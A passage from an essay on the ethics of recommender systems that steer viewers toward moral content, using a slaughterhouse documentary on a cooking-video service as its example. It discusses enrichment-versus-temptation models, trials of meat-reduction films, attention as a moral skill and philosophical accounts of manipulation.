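choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation
```

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much enrichment counts when she chooses. In the simulations it is typically about 0.25. When she rates something afterwards, she uses a similar formula with a higher weight, typically about 0.75, because people tend to reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

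Suppose the cooking viewer has been meaning to find out how the animals she eats are killed, but keeps putting it off. With the typical weights, her options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen disasters compilation | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Knife-skills lesson | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Slaughterhouse documentary | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
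| Another app (outside option) | 1 | 7 | 5.50 | – |

If the service offers all three videos, she watches the kitchen disasters and gets 2 units of enrichment. A well-meaning designer might offer only the documentary, but then she opens the other app and gets 1. The service does best by offering only the knife-skills lesson, which she prefers to the other app, so she stays and gets 6.

The main practical point of Anwar and colleagues' paper is that a recommender should maximise the enrichment of what people consume, which may be quite different from the enrichment of what it recommends. Adding an item can also do harm, because a tempting one may draw the user away from something she would have valued more. They prove that, if the service knows everything except which outside option is currently available, the best policy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment,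 counting the enrichment she would get from the outside option if she turned the item down.

The policy can have the odd result that the service should recommend something because the user will turn it down. Suppose her alternative is dinner with a friend instead of the other app, and dinner has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3. This gives dinner a choice score of 4.25, so if the service recommended the knife-skills lesson, she would stay at home and get 6 units of enrichment instead of 8. The service should now recommend the documentary, because she will turn it down and go to dinner. When her alternative is unknown, it should do this only if the probability of dinner is above about 71%. Anwar and colleagues give the similar example of a student who should be revising for an exam. Their system might show her an informational video about language models because it is dull enough that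 she would go back to revising.

Their method beat all four simpler rankers in simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items. When the outside options were mostly tempting and of little value, even ranking by clicks or pure temptation did better than ranking by enrichment or ratings, because it kept people away from something worse. The researchers' example is a user who watches cat videos instead of gambling online. But the simulated users chose by the model's own formula. The test on real film ratings relied on invented records of what people had been offered and chosen, and on the assumption that ratings measure enrichment perfectly. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that real users would end up better off.

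#### Whose standards count

Anwar and colleagues insist that they are "not imposing any moral constraints" beyond what users already want. They deny that their system is "pro-social", and they say that choosing enrichment over clicks isn't really paternalism but a choice about which side of the user to serve. As an argument for steering, their reasoning has these steps:

1. People often choose tempting items over ones they value more.
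2. A recommender that follows their choices therefore serves them badly by their own standards.
3. A service that can identify what they value may lead them toward it.

This argument supports a target better than the criticism of clicks alone, because it establishes where the target should come from. It also limits the designer. If the cooking viewer has no wish to know about slaughter, the documentary's enrichment for her might be 1, however important the designer thinks the film is, and the designer would then have no reason under the model to lead her to it.

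It is hard to find out what a user values. The researchers rely on ratings, which they assume depend less on temptation than choices do. But ratings can mislead too. People may give five stars to a solemn film because they think they ought to admire it, and the model would count this as enrichment. Designers could also label anything they look down on as a temptation. Someone who watches kitchen disasters after a hard day may be doing what she wants, on reflection as well as at the time.

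As a remedy, the researchers suggest letting users choose at the start between this system and one based on engagement. They expect users would always choose theirs, at least if we think of a person as having a reflective self that makes such choices and an impulsive one that picks the videos. An experiment by Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, gives some reason for doubt. He first measured people's preferences, then had them make choices with the help of personalised recommendation algorithms. People were willing to pay for better recommendations, but they underestimated how much they would gain. If switching takes any money or effort, some will stay with a system that serves them worse. Schleef wasn't studying temptation, so his result doesn't show how many would choose the enriching system if switching took no money or effort.

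Offering a viewer the choice is still much better than guessing her standards, because she can then express them herself. Many viewers would welcome the help, as shown by the people who set limits on their own phones.

### Effects on other people

These arguments all leave out people who don't use the service, though recommendations often affect them. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) mentions products that damage the environment and driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. A driver may be happy with her route, even on reflection and with full information, when residents are unhappy about the traffic.

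The argument for a socially beneficial target starts from these effects. Users have little reason to consider them, and a recommender that serves users well won't account for them either. The operator can foresee the harm and could reduce it by ranking differently. People who can easily reduce a harm they help to cause have a reason to do so. On this view, the operator may therefore aim its recommendations at reducing the harm, even if users would have preferred something else.

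In their 2022 review of human values in recommenders, Stray and colleagues accept that society may suffer if designers attend only to the well-being of individuals. To draw up a list of relevant values, they combined earlier lists and then consulted about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a network of academic, industry, media and civil-society organisations. They don't present the list as universal, and many of its values conflict with each other, such as free expression and safety.

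Companies already turn such values into rankings, usually in three steps that the 2021 paper describes. They identify a problem, train a classifier on examples people have labelled, and use its scores to change what the recommender shows. For the video service, this might mean deciding that viewers know too little about farming, paying people to label videos that explain it well, and ranking those videos higher. The method works for almost any aim if people can label examples of it. But designers tend to notice problems that affect them and their friends first, so the process tends to favour their moral views. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) makes the same criticism of recommenders built for social good, and calls for the people affected to help design them.

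#### Fabbri's compromise

In *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, Fabbri (2023) tries to direct recommendations toward the good of society without overriding users. He adopts a framework with four stakeholders: users, the providers whose items the system recommends, the platform, and society. He acknowledges that companies have little incentive to change profitable systems, and that users may object to seeing content that someone chose for them in advance and that is unrelated to their preferences.

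Fabbri's answer draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of pro-ethical design, which changes the information people have when they choose but not their options. The designer makes users stop and choose before they can go on, without determining their choice. A recommender could ask them about the content it is going to suggest or the categories it is using, ideally in conversation. He argues that this would make people more aware of what their preferences lead to. Companies would also have a reason to cooperate, since they would learn what users say they want.

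The cooking service might ask, "Would you like to see how the animals in these recipes are raised and killed?" This raises the subject gently, and some viewers who would never have searched for such a film would say yes. But if a viewer says no, the service has to go back to lamb recipes, and she affects animals as much as before. Fabbri's method protects her choice by giving up the target. That makes sense if the aim is to help her decide, but it is harder to reconcile with an argument based on harm to others, because we don't usually let the person causing a harm decide whether it matters. A designer who takes that argument seriously will want to go further than Fabbri allows, and will then have to answer the objection about users' freedom that Fabbri was trying to avoid.

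#### Weighing one group against another

Benefit to society is also difficult to calculate. Milano, in *Evaluating recommender systems*, points out that the people a recommendation affects may not match the stakeholders the system recognises, and that it may be impossible to compare their interests from a neutral standpoint. Documentaries about slaughter might matter to animals, farmers, abattoir workers and people harmed by livestock emissions, as well as to viewers who find them upsetting. There is no agreed way to weigh a viewer's distress against a slightly smaller demand for lamb.

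Designers could reply that leaving the feed alone is also a trade-off, and it gives outsiders no weight. They don't need an exact rate when the benefit is large and users lose little. This reply is good in principle, but it depends on evidence that the benefit is real. The largest trial of feeds altered to reduce polarization detected no change in the harms that people fear polarization causes. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions", a stand-in for well-being. According to Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, by 2021 it had published nothing about whether this made anyone better off.

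An aim that sounds beneficial can also work against the documentary. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon suggest that a recommender might filter out text that predictably makes people angry, but warn that this could suppress anger people ought to feel, such as anger at genocide or at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. A service that aimed to spare its viewers distress would rank films about slaughter low because they upset people.

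### What each argument supports

The four kinds of target from the cooking example need different justifications:

| Target | Most promising argument | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Item: she watches one slaughterhouse film | Temptation | She wants to know what it shows and keeps putting it off |
| Topic: she sees more about meat production | No neutral ranking | These videos suit her about as well as those they replace |
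| Attitude: she comes to disapprove of industrial slaughter | Benefit to others | The change prevents serious harm that less intrusive measures wouldn't |
| Habit: she checks where her meat comes from | Temptation, or benefit to others | She already wants the habit, or it reliably reduces harm |

The criticism of preference satisfaction doesn't appear in the table because it doesn't support any particular target by itself. It helps a designer answer people who say the service should just recommend whatever users click on, but she still needs one of the other arguments to justify a particular target.

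The attitude target is the hardest to justify. The temptation argument can't support it unless the viewer already wants to disapprove of slaughter, and few people want that before they have seen the evidence. The neutrality argument requires designers to predict the effects of each ranking, which they can't yet do for attitudes. The remaining argument is that the change benefits animals and other people, but it does so only if it lasts and affects what the viewer buys. A designer might instead claim that disapproving would make the viewer a better person, but that claim needs its own defence.

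Two of the arguments are stronger together. Where several videos would suit the viewer about equally well, her interests don't determine which should come first, and a benefit to others is a good reason to choose one. The service could then favour the lamb recipe filmed on a well-run farm, or the lentil recipe over an equally appealing beef one, and she would lose almost nothing. This justifies a standing preference between close alternatives, but not using a long series of them to bring her to a film she would have refused at the start.

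## Morally challenging material as the target

Material is morally challenging for someone if it calls her own conduct or values into question. A slaughterhouse documentary challenges a viewer who eats lamb, but it would hardly challenge a vegan, who already agrees with its message. So a service can't find such material just by labelling films. It also has to know, or guess, how each viewer lives.

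Other content can resemble morally challenging material. A film about Mongolian throat singing might be completely unfamiliar to the viewer but require nothing of her. A speech by a politician she opposes may infuriate her, but it usually attacks her party rather than her own conduct. A horror film is unpleasant but doesn't suggest that she has done wrong. She can simply enjoy agreeing with a post that condemns a stranger for kicking a dog.

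Recommender systems that rank by engagement already favour posts that condemn strangers. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, cite research finding that moralised content tends to get more engagement than neutral content because people react to it more strongly. A feed full of moral outrage can therefore contain almost nothing that makes its reader uneasy about her own behaviour.

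Fiction can be challenging too, though less predictably. *AI & Agency*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, describes a man called Bob who leaves prison in 2025 after serving 37 years for a crime he didn't commit. He has no viewing history for a recommender to use. Students discuss whether he might be a different person in a year if it sent him to *Nickel Boys* and *The Zone of Interest* rather than to a horror film. *The Zone of Interest* follows the family of the commandant of Auschwitz, who live comfortably beside the camp. It challenges viewers only if they wonder what they have learned to ignore, and some might watch it as a film about the Nazis and feel no unease about themselves.

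### Why show people what they avoid

Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, describe what psychologists call the "meat paradox". In several developed countries, most people have ethical concerns about factory farming, yet nearly everyone eats meat or other animal products. Many also seem to deliberately avoid information about the consequences. People who avoid a subject don't click on it, so a ranker that learns from clicks will score films about factory farming low for them, even if they would say, when asked, that the treatment of animals matters a great deal.

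That explains why people rarely see these films, but a designer still needs a reason to think they should. One possible reason is that people have a duty to pay attention to some things. Schuster and Lazar argue that many such duties derive from duties to act, since nobody can save a drowning child without noticing her. Other duties to pay attention hold even when nothing further depends on them. Suppose a child puts herself to bed and sleeps soundly while her babysitter stares at a phone all evening. The babysitter has been negligent, even though her inattention did no harm. Schuster and Lazar also think that Americans plausibly owed it to each other to pay attention to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

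They don't discuss slaughterhouses, but the drowning child example suggests an argument about them. If the cooking viewer ought not to pay for cruelty, she ought to find out whether she is doing so. Many people would deny that buying lamb is paying for cruelty, and some would deny that cruelty to animals matters much. Even if she has this duty, her phone, clothes and taxes may connect her with other wrongs, and she has limited time to look into them. The argument also doesn't show that a video service may hold her to her duties.

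Another possible reason is that people need a challenge to grow morally. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* seems to offer a framework for this. Rodriguez and Watkins propose "eudaemonic systems", which would help people flourish by matching them to jobs, friends, books and places to live that suit their nature. They count learning to flourish as moral development, and quote the philosopher David Norton, who thought that everyone has all the virtues in latent form and the problem is to discover the conditions that bring them out. A slaughterhouse film might be one of those conditions for the cooking viewer.

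But Rodriguez and Watkins would probably have to leave the film out. Their system aims at a life "devoid of pretense, doubt, and ultimately, fear", in a part of the world that makes sense to the person. The most ambitious version, which they call "pre-conate", would detect signs of coming discontent and deal with the cause before the person felt any need. A morally challenging film creates doubt in someone who was content. Thinking it through might leave her more settled in the end, but she would first go through the discontent that a pre-conate system exists to prevent.

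### What happens to people who watch

No published trial seems to have tested a recommender with a moral target on live users. The closest is probably Luo and colleagues' bedtime campaign, which targeted viewers' sleep but kept them up later. Researchers have run many trials of films and articles about meat, but they ask or pay people to watch or read them. A recommender also has to get people to choose the material and stay with it.

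Figures from Mathur and colleagues suggest how hard this is. In 2019 the Humane League, an animal charity, used social media advertising to send people to websites built around documentaries. The advertising produced 13 million visits and 8 million minutes of viewing, an average of about 37 seconds a visit. One of the films, *Good For Us*, lasts 20 minutes. Some visitors may have watched to the end, but most must have left quickly.

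The researchers tested the film *Good For Us* in three randomised trials. It combines footage from factory farms and slaughterhouses with arguments about health and the environment. The control group watched a motivational talk of the same length. In the first and third trials, the researchers disguised the follow-up as an unrelated food survey so that participants wouldn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

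| Trial | People who finished | What researchers measured | Film group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 574 | Animal products eaten in a week, 12 days later | 0.3 ounces less (95% interval: 6.1 less to 5.5 more) |
| Second | 300 | Intention to cut down, straight after the film | 68% against 20% |
| Third, with pledges and reminders | 217 | Animal products eaten in a week, 14 days later | 2.5 ounces less (8.8 less to 3.9 more) |

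The film greatly changed what people said they would do but had no detectable effect on what they ate. In the third trial, 60% of the film group pledged to reduce or give up at least one animal product, and the researchers emailed them reminders of their plans. People may have meant their pledges and not followed through, or they may have said what seemed polite after watching a film about suffering animals. There was also no clear change in attitudes to animal welfare in the first and third trials, which would disappoint a designer who wanted to change attitudes.

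These results don't rule out a modest effect. The interval in the first trial includes a reduction of six ounces (about 170 grams) a week, and only a third of the participants in the third trial came back. A supplementary analysis of the first trial estimated a reduction of 8.8 ounces among people who had paid attention to the film, but this is hard to reconcile with the main result, a reduction of a third of an ounce. About three-quarters of the film group passed the attention check, so if each of them had cut 8.8 ounces, the group's average would have fallen by nearly seven ounces.

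A later trial found a clear effect on what people ordered. Kramer and Landry (2024), in *Worldviews and Behavior*, measured how a documentary about industrial pork production affects people's diets and worldviews. According to Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?*, 1,149 students watched either 16 minutes of the Australian film *Dominion* or a film about forest fungi. They chose a meal from a café menu before the film, straight after it and a week later, with a 50% chance of getting a voucher for one of their choices.

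Torrella (2025) reports in *Meat consumption is rising. Could this animal cruelty video slow it down?* that 90.1% of the students chose meat before watching *Dominion*, about 66% did straight afterwards, and 77.9% did a week later. By then, half of the effect had gone. Demand for pork fell most. Provisional figures in Stanford University's *How the Sausage Is Made* put the drop at 48.5% at first and 26.2% after a week.

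Kramer and Landry suggest that *Dominion* may be a better film than those in earlier trials. It may also be easier to change one menu choice than a week of meals. The vouchers gave students a reason to answer honestly, but students who saw the same menu before and after a film about pigs could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Mathur and colleagues did more to hide their purpose.

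The students reported a lot of sadness and disgust, but shame was the only emotion clearly associated with switching to a meatless meal. This fits the idea of a moral challenge, because shame is about oneself, whereas people can be sad about what others do to pigs. But shame may not have caused the change, since students who already felt guilty about eating bacon may have been both quicker to feel ashamed and readier to give it up.

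Written appeals to eat less meat have had small effects at most. VegNews' *Study* describes a trial in which 2,237 people read an article about eating less meat, giving it up, or walking for exercise. Reducetarian Foundation's *Study* (2016) puts the effect five weeks later at one serving a month, or 6.5%. The foundation campaigns for eating less meat, and participants reported their own eating. In other experiments with opinion articles, summarised in Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*, the effects lasted only among some demographic groups. The articles also encouraged people to think that others were cutting down on meat. Footage of factory farms had the opposite effect, so a designer who shows viewers how bad farms are may leave them feeling that others don't mind.

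In a trial of two videos about farmed pigs, 37% of those who saw one video and 38% of those who saw the other said a month later that they had eaten no pork since, compared with 33% of the control group, according to Faunalytics' *How Does Video Outreach Impact Pork Consumption*. The most encouraging claim about duration concerns a lesson on climate change. The information reduced students' meat consumption for three years, according to the title of a 2023 paper by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante listed by the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. Students may find it easier to accept facts about the climate than the suggestion that they have been complicit in cruelty.

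In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, Stanford's Humane and Sustainable Food Lab reviewed the most rigorous trials and concluded that no theory, persuasive message or delivery method is well validated. Campaigns against only red and processed meat had an effect size of 0.25, more than three times that of campaigns against all animal products (Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*). But someone who replaces beef with chicken may cause more animals to suffer, because chickens are so much smaller. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the review for leaving out small studies, handling missing data badly and guessing at many effect sizes, so the exact averages may be unreliable. Still, the disguised trials in *Good For Us* point to the same conclusion as the review.

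Humanitarian films show a similar gap between feeling and attitude. In *A Randomized Controlled Study on the Effects of a Documentary*, college students who watched a film about older people in pain became more empathetic, mainly because they got better at taking another person's perspective, but their overall ageism scores didn't improve. In *A Creative Approach to Knowledge Translation*, viewers of short films about refugees and mental illness said the films had made them more compassionate and less prejudiced. *Good For Us* also did well on this kind of self-report.

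A photograph may be enough to remind people that meat comes from animals. A British university cafeteria put photographs of living animals next to the dishes made from them, such as a cow beside the beef bolognese. Across 3,674 meals, the odds that a customer chose a vegetarian dish were 22% higher than in an earlier period without the photographs, according to the food-research platform TABLE, though something else may have changed between the two periods. A recommender could easily copy this method by showing a live lamb beside a lamb recipe, and it would reach viewers who never play a documentary.

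A proper trial of the cooking service would have to count everyone whose feed it changed, including people who scrolled past every film. It would also need better data than surveys can provide. Of 189 people in a German study of a clip from *Cowspiracy* and an online lecture, only 80 answered the questionnaire a year later (Faunalytics' *Using Visual Media To Highlight Meat’s Environmental Impact*). *Changing Hearts and Plates* used records of more than 200,000 campus food purchases to compare students randomly given a pamphlet about farmed animals with students given an unrelated one. A video service could do the same with a supermarket's help, if its viewers agreed.

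### Attention as a moral skill

Schuster and Lazar would still object even if the films did change people and the service always picked the right ones, because they regard paying attention well as a moral skill. Like any skill, it has standards of success, improves with practice and depends on the tools people use. A small child may stare at a woman in a wheelchair, but an adult has learned, from being told not to stare and from people's reactions, to notice her needs without treating her only as a wheelchair user.

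On this view, we can judge someone's attention by its object, its amount, its kind and the reasons behind it. A swimmer who notices a drowning child but keeps thinking about his lap time gives the right object too little attention. A babysitter who watches a child only because she fears a lawsuit has a poor reason for her attention. The video service can choose an object for the viewer and perhaps hold her attention for an hour, but it can't give her good reasons of her own.

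Schuster and Lazar describe someone who reads a depressed friend's posts only because his feed shows them. If the posts vanish, he forgets about her and soon isn't much of a friend. A viewer who thinks about farm animals only while the service promotes films about them is in the same position. If she thought about them because they mattered to her, she would keep doing so after the promotion ended.

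They also worry that people who rely on a recommender will get worse at directing their own attention. Drivers who always use an automatic gearbox become bad at driving a manual. People in partly self-driving cars stop watching the road closely enough to step in when the car makes a mistake, sometimes with fatal results. Likewise, a viewer who trusts a service to bring her whatever matters may stop searching on her own, and then fail to notice what it leaves out. This could happen even if every recommendation were good, and good recommendations would make her more complacent.

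The evidence for this is thin, as Schuster and Lazar acknowledge. It is indirect and correlational, and they blame platforms for denying researchers the necessary access. One study they cite found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but distractible people may be more inclined to use several media at once. None of these studies measured whether recommendations make people worse at noticing what matters morally.

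The comparison with gearboxes also fits some kinds of steering better than others. An automatic gearbox changes gear for the driver every time, whereas a driving instructor points out a hazard so that the learner will spot the next one herself. A documentary could work like an instructor. A viewer who sees how some farms keep hens might start reading egg-box labels without a recommender prompting her. If she had never thought about farm animals before, she also had little skill in this area to lose.

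So the objection is strongest against a service that permanently takes over the whole job of choosing. Rodriguez and Watkins come close to proposing such a service. In their ideal, people would choose jobs, partners and books through "a deep computational understanding" of what they need, rather than through the advice of family and friends, and would take it "on faith" that the algorithm knows best. A service designed to train its viewers' attention would instead steer them less once they began to search for themselves.

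### Disagreement, deference and distress

People disagree about whether killing animals for food is wrong. If one service may lead its viewers toward films against slaughter, another could lead its viewers toward films against abortion or against leaving their religion, and its staff might be just as sincere. Stray and colleagues list defining values and settling conflicts between them as an open problem for recommender systems in general.

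One reply is to steer people toward several opposing views. The service could recommend the slaughterhouse documentary along with a film by a shepherd who defends killing animals she has raised well, and another by a vegan who thinks even the shepherd does wrong. The service would no longer aim to make the viewer disapprove of slaughter, but it would still aim to make her examine what she does, whatever she concludes.

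Somebody still has to decide which views deserve a film. If the service ranks the three films by predicted clicks, most meat eaters would probably get the shepherd, who tells them that eating meat is fine. To preserve the challenge, the service would have to show each viewer at least one film that criticised how they lived. Viewers might not enjoy that, as the *Challenging Stereotypes* feed, which went against people's political expectations, left its users with a worse experience.

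The objection from deference is that viewers should reach moral conclusions by their own reasoning, not by adopting a designer's. A good documentary partly answers this because it gives the viewer evidence she can assess for herself. She may even decide that the abattoir looks better run than she had feared. But she still depends on the designer's judgement about which facts are worth her time, and she can't easily tell what the designer left out.

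People depend on teachers and friends in the same way without failing to be morally independent. But a viewer can ask a friend why he wants her to see something. Schuster and Lazar point out that an ordinary recommender can't give a moral reason for its choices, because they come from patterns in data that even its engineers can't interpret. A deliberate target has an advantage here, because the designer who picked the slaughterhouse film had a reason and could tell viewers what it was.

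Films also vary in how much they leave viewers to judge. In *When Food Safety Goes Viral*, students discussed *Poisoned*, a documentary about contaminated food. Several thought its makers had filmed and edited it to provoke fear or frustration, and worried that such emotions get in the way of critical thinking. One complained that the film had cut most of what two government officials said. A designer who wants viewers to think for themselves should prefer films that present opposing views fully, even if those films persuade fewer people.

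Distress is a more immediate harm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 people about recommendations that upset them. One watched horror by day but found it awful when it appeared at night, so a film that someone is willing to see may still be recommended at a bad time. The service may also lack information about who is watching. Ethics Unwrapped describes parents who share an account with their children, aged 12 and 15. Because the account is full of the war and action films the parents like, the system suggests *The Kite Runner*, which includes the rape of a child.

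Liu and colleagues built a tool that lets people describe in conversation what they don't want to see, then hides it. They tested it for a week with 24 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and report that it helped them express and filter out what they wanted to avoid. The cooking viewer could use such a tool to block slaughterhouse films at dinner time, or permanently. A designer who thinks she ought to face such films may not know, for example, that her father died in the abattoir where he worked. In the *Dominion* trial, disgust wasn't clearly associated with changing meals, which gives some reason to think that a service could choose less gruesome films without losing much of the effect.

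del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI‑powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, offer a way to build such protections into the design. They divide autonomy into competence, roughly the ability to make and carry out one's own decisions, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those decisions are one's own. They then arrange these ideas in a "value hierarchy", a method for turning a broad value into specific design requirements, and apply it to a speculative recommender.

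For the cooking service, competence might require that viewers can find the opposing films and know roughly what they will see. Authenticity might require that they can say which of their habits they want to examine. These two requirements can conflict. A documentary makes the viewer more competent by telling her where her meat comes from, but if she ends up with the attitude the designer planned, she may wonder whether it is authentically hers. Whether her later approval would settle that question is a separate problem.

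Schuster and Lazar's own proposal, "attention guardians", relies more on conversation. These assistants, based on language models, would ask people about their values, read what platforms offer and give reasons for what they recommend. One of their imaginary users asks not to see infuriating content "unless it's really important". The cooking viewer could ask for one film a month that challenges how she eats, and never in the evening. Users would pay by subscription, so the assistant's maker would have less reason to maximise their viewing time. Schuster and Lazar admit that hackers could take over such an assistant and that people may not bother to train one.

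An attention guardian could be useful even to viewers who avoid the subject and won't ask for a challenge. Most people in several countries already say that factory farming troubles them. An assistant that asked these viewers about their values would often learn of this concern, which an engagement ranker misses because they never click on material about it. The assistant could then ask whether they wanted to do anything about it.

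## Manipulation and paternalism

If the video service asked the cooking viewer whether she wanted to see how lambs are slaughtered, it would not be manipulating her. Suppose it instead plans an influence path without telling her. Over six weeks it recommends a lamb stew, then a stew cooked on the farm that raised the lamb, then a shepherd's account of her year, then a chef's visit to an abattoir, and finally the slaughterhouse documentary. Every video is accurate, and she enjoys them. By the sixth week she is curious enough to choose the documentary herself. She never learns that the service had picked it before she watched the first video.

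Some people would call this manipulation and others would call it good programming. The main philosophical definitions of manipulation disagree about it too.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. They call influence covert when the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, an explanation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

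The steering is covert because the viewer, though she knows that software picks her videos, assumes it picks what she will like. She could not learn otherwise from any single video, and would have to compare weeks of recommendations to suspect a plan.

It is less clear that the path exploits a weakness. It relies partly on people's interests growing out of what they already know, which is how anyone learns anything, and partly on people's failure to notice gradual change, which does look like a weakness. The service exploits that weakness if it takes small steps so that she won't see where they lead and refuse, but not if it takes them because the abattoir film would make no sense without the farm film. The published planners take small steps mainly to keep users from refusing.

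People also manipulate each other openly, so hidden influence can't fully account for manipulation. The target of a guilt trip usually knows what is happening, and so does a parent whose teenager nags for a phone. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation too. If the service put the documentary at the top of the viewer's feed every evening until she gave in, that would be a kind of nagging, and she would know it was happening. An influence path avoids this pressure by rarely showing her anything she is likely to refuse.

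In another version of the view, manipulators hide their intentions, even if their influence is obvious. Radim Belohrad, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions other than their real ones. This describes the path well. If the service labelled the shepherd's video "Because you watched lamb stew", the label would be true but leave out the main reason for the recommendation.

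### Bypassing reason

Many people think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages and hypnosis, at least as films portray them, but not the path of recommended videos, because the viewer watches each video, thinks about it and can disagree with it. If the definition covers any non-rational influence, it is far too broad. Every feed would be manipulative, because people click more on whatever is at the top of a list, and so would dressing up for a job interview, an example the encyclopedia uses.

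More careful accounts of manipulation focus on how an influence affects a person's response to reasons. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If a service steers a viewer to a documentary that gives her good evidence about something that matters to her, the steering has helped her respond to reasons. If the service also buried films by farmers who dispute that evidence, it has interfered, even though she saw nothing false.

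Michael Klenk regards manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Path planners are open to this charge because the 2024 re-ranking formula has no term for whether a video gives the viewer a reason to move toward the target. A careful documentary and a clip of a film star calling lamb disgusting would rank equally if users were equally likely to watch them and they moved users equally far. So on Klenk's view, even a path made entirely of honest videos could be manipulative if their honesty was just luck. A designer could avoid the charge by restricting the planner to films whose evidence she had checked.

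### Faulty beliefs and desires

On a third view, manipulating people means tricking them into a faulty state of mind. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on what matters less to her choice.

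Honest videos won't give the viewer false beliefs about farms, but after six weeks she might wrongly think that cooks everywhere have started talking about slaughter. Whether she now gives slaughter too much attention depends on how much it matters, and people who disagree about meat disagree about that.

Whether steering is manipulative also depends on whose standards count. Claudia Mills says that manipulators know the reasons they offer are bad. By that standard, a sincere vegan who planned a sequence of videos would not be manipulating viewers, but a marketer of meat substitutes who planned the same sequence while believing the videos were nonsense would be. Other philosophers ask whether the resulting state of mind is actually faulty, whatever the influencer believes. By their standard, the vegan manipulates viewers if she is wrong about meat.

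People can easily call an influence manipulative just because they dislike its aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left mostly supported nudges when the examples served a liberal agenda and opposed the same nudges when the examples served a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse. Anyone judging a recommender that steers users toward a documentary can check for this bias by imagining that it steers them in the same way toward a film against abortion. Someone who objects in only one case is objecting to the content being promoted rather than the method.

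Shlomo Cohen has given up on strictly defining manipulation and instead lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative. These include exploiting vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The path clearly lacks transparency and departs from what viewers expect, but it exploits a vulnerability only to some extent, and its effects may be welcome. It is therefore a borderline case, though a designer could easily make it more manipulative.

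### Pushing impressionable users harder

Steering is worse when it pushes hardest on the people who are easiest to influence. The 2022 planner's personal factor is an attempt to do this. For example, the video service might take six weeks to lead most viewers to the documentary but only one week to lead those it rates as impressionable.

This clearly fits Susser and colleagues' definition, because the service now targets people for a weakness in how they decide. It also fits Joel Rudinow's older definition, in which people manipulate by deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness". The word "supposed" matters because the personal factor probably doesn't measure openness to influence. A designer who believes it does is still trying to manipulate users, just as a con artist who misjudges which strangers are gullible is still trying to con them.

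The designer could reply that being easily influenced isn't always a weakness. Some viewers change their minds quickly because they recognise good evidence, and few people object when teachers give quick students harder material sooner. But other viewers go along with whatever they see, and both kinds would look receptive in the data. To tell them apart, the service could check whether the same people shift just as readily toward films that celebrate industrial farming. The 2022 planner can't make this distinction, because it gives each user a single number that applies to every target. A service that could identify suggestible viewers could choose to steer them more slowly.

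Good intentions don't necessarily make manipulation acceptable either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He probably does the right thing overall, but a non-manipulative way would have been better. Similarly, if the video service could interest the viewer in the documentary by telling her about it, it would have little excuse for steering her to it without her knowledge.

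### Teachers and editors

Other people lead us to ideas and news we didn't choose, and we often thank them for it. A biology teacher may spend weeks on fossils and pigeon breeding before she introduces evolution to a class that is inclined to reject it. A newspaper editor puts a distant famine on the front page although more readers would choose the football coverage. If these are acceptable, it seems odd to condemn a recommender system for steering users toward chosen content.

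| | Teacher's syllabus | Editor's front page | Undisclosed influence path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know that someone is leading them? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does everyone get the same sequence? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Can they leave? | Not easily, if the course is compulsory | Yes | Yes, if they know there is something to leave |
| Who can object to the choices? | Students, parents, colleagues | Readers, rivals, owners | Almost nobody outside the service |

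The most important factor is whether people know the role of whoever is influencing them. Students expect a teacher to change what they think, and can keep that in mind as they listen. Suppose a private cooking tutor secretly chooses each dish to turn her pupils into vegetarians. The pupils can leave at any time or complain to her directly, but they would still feel used if they found out, because they hired her to teach them to cook. The video service is like the tutor, because its viewers came for recipes and assume that it is trying to supply them.

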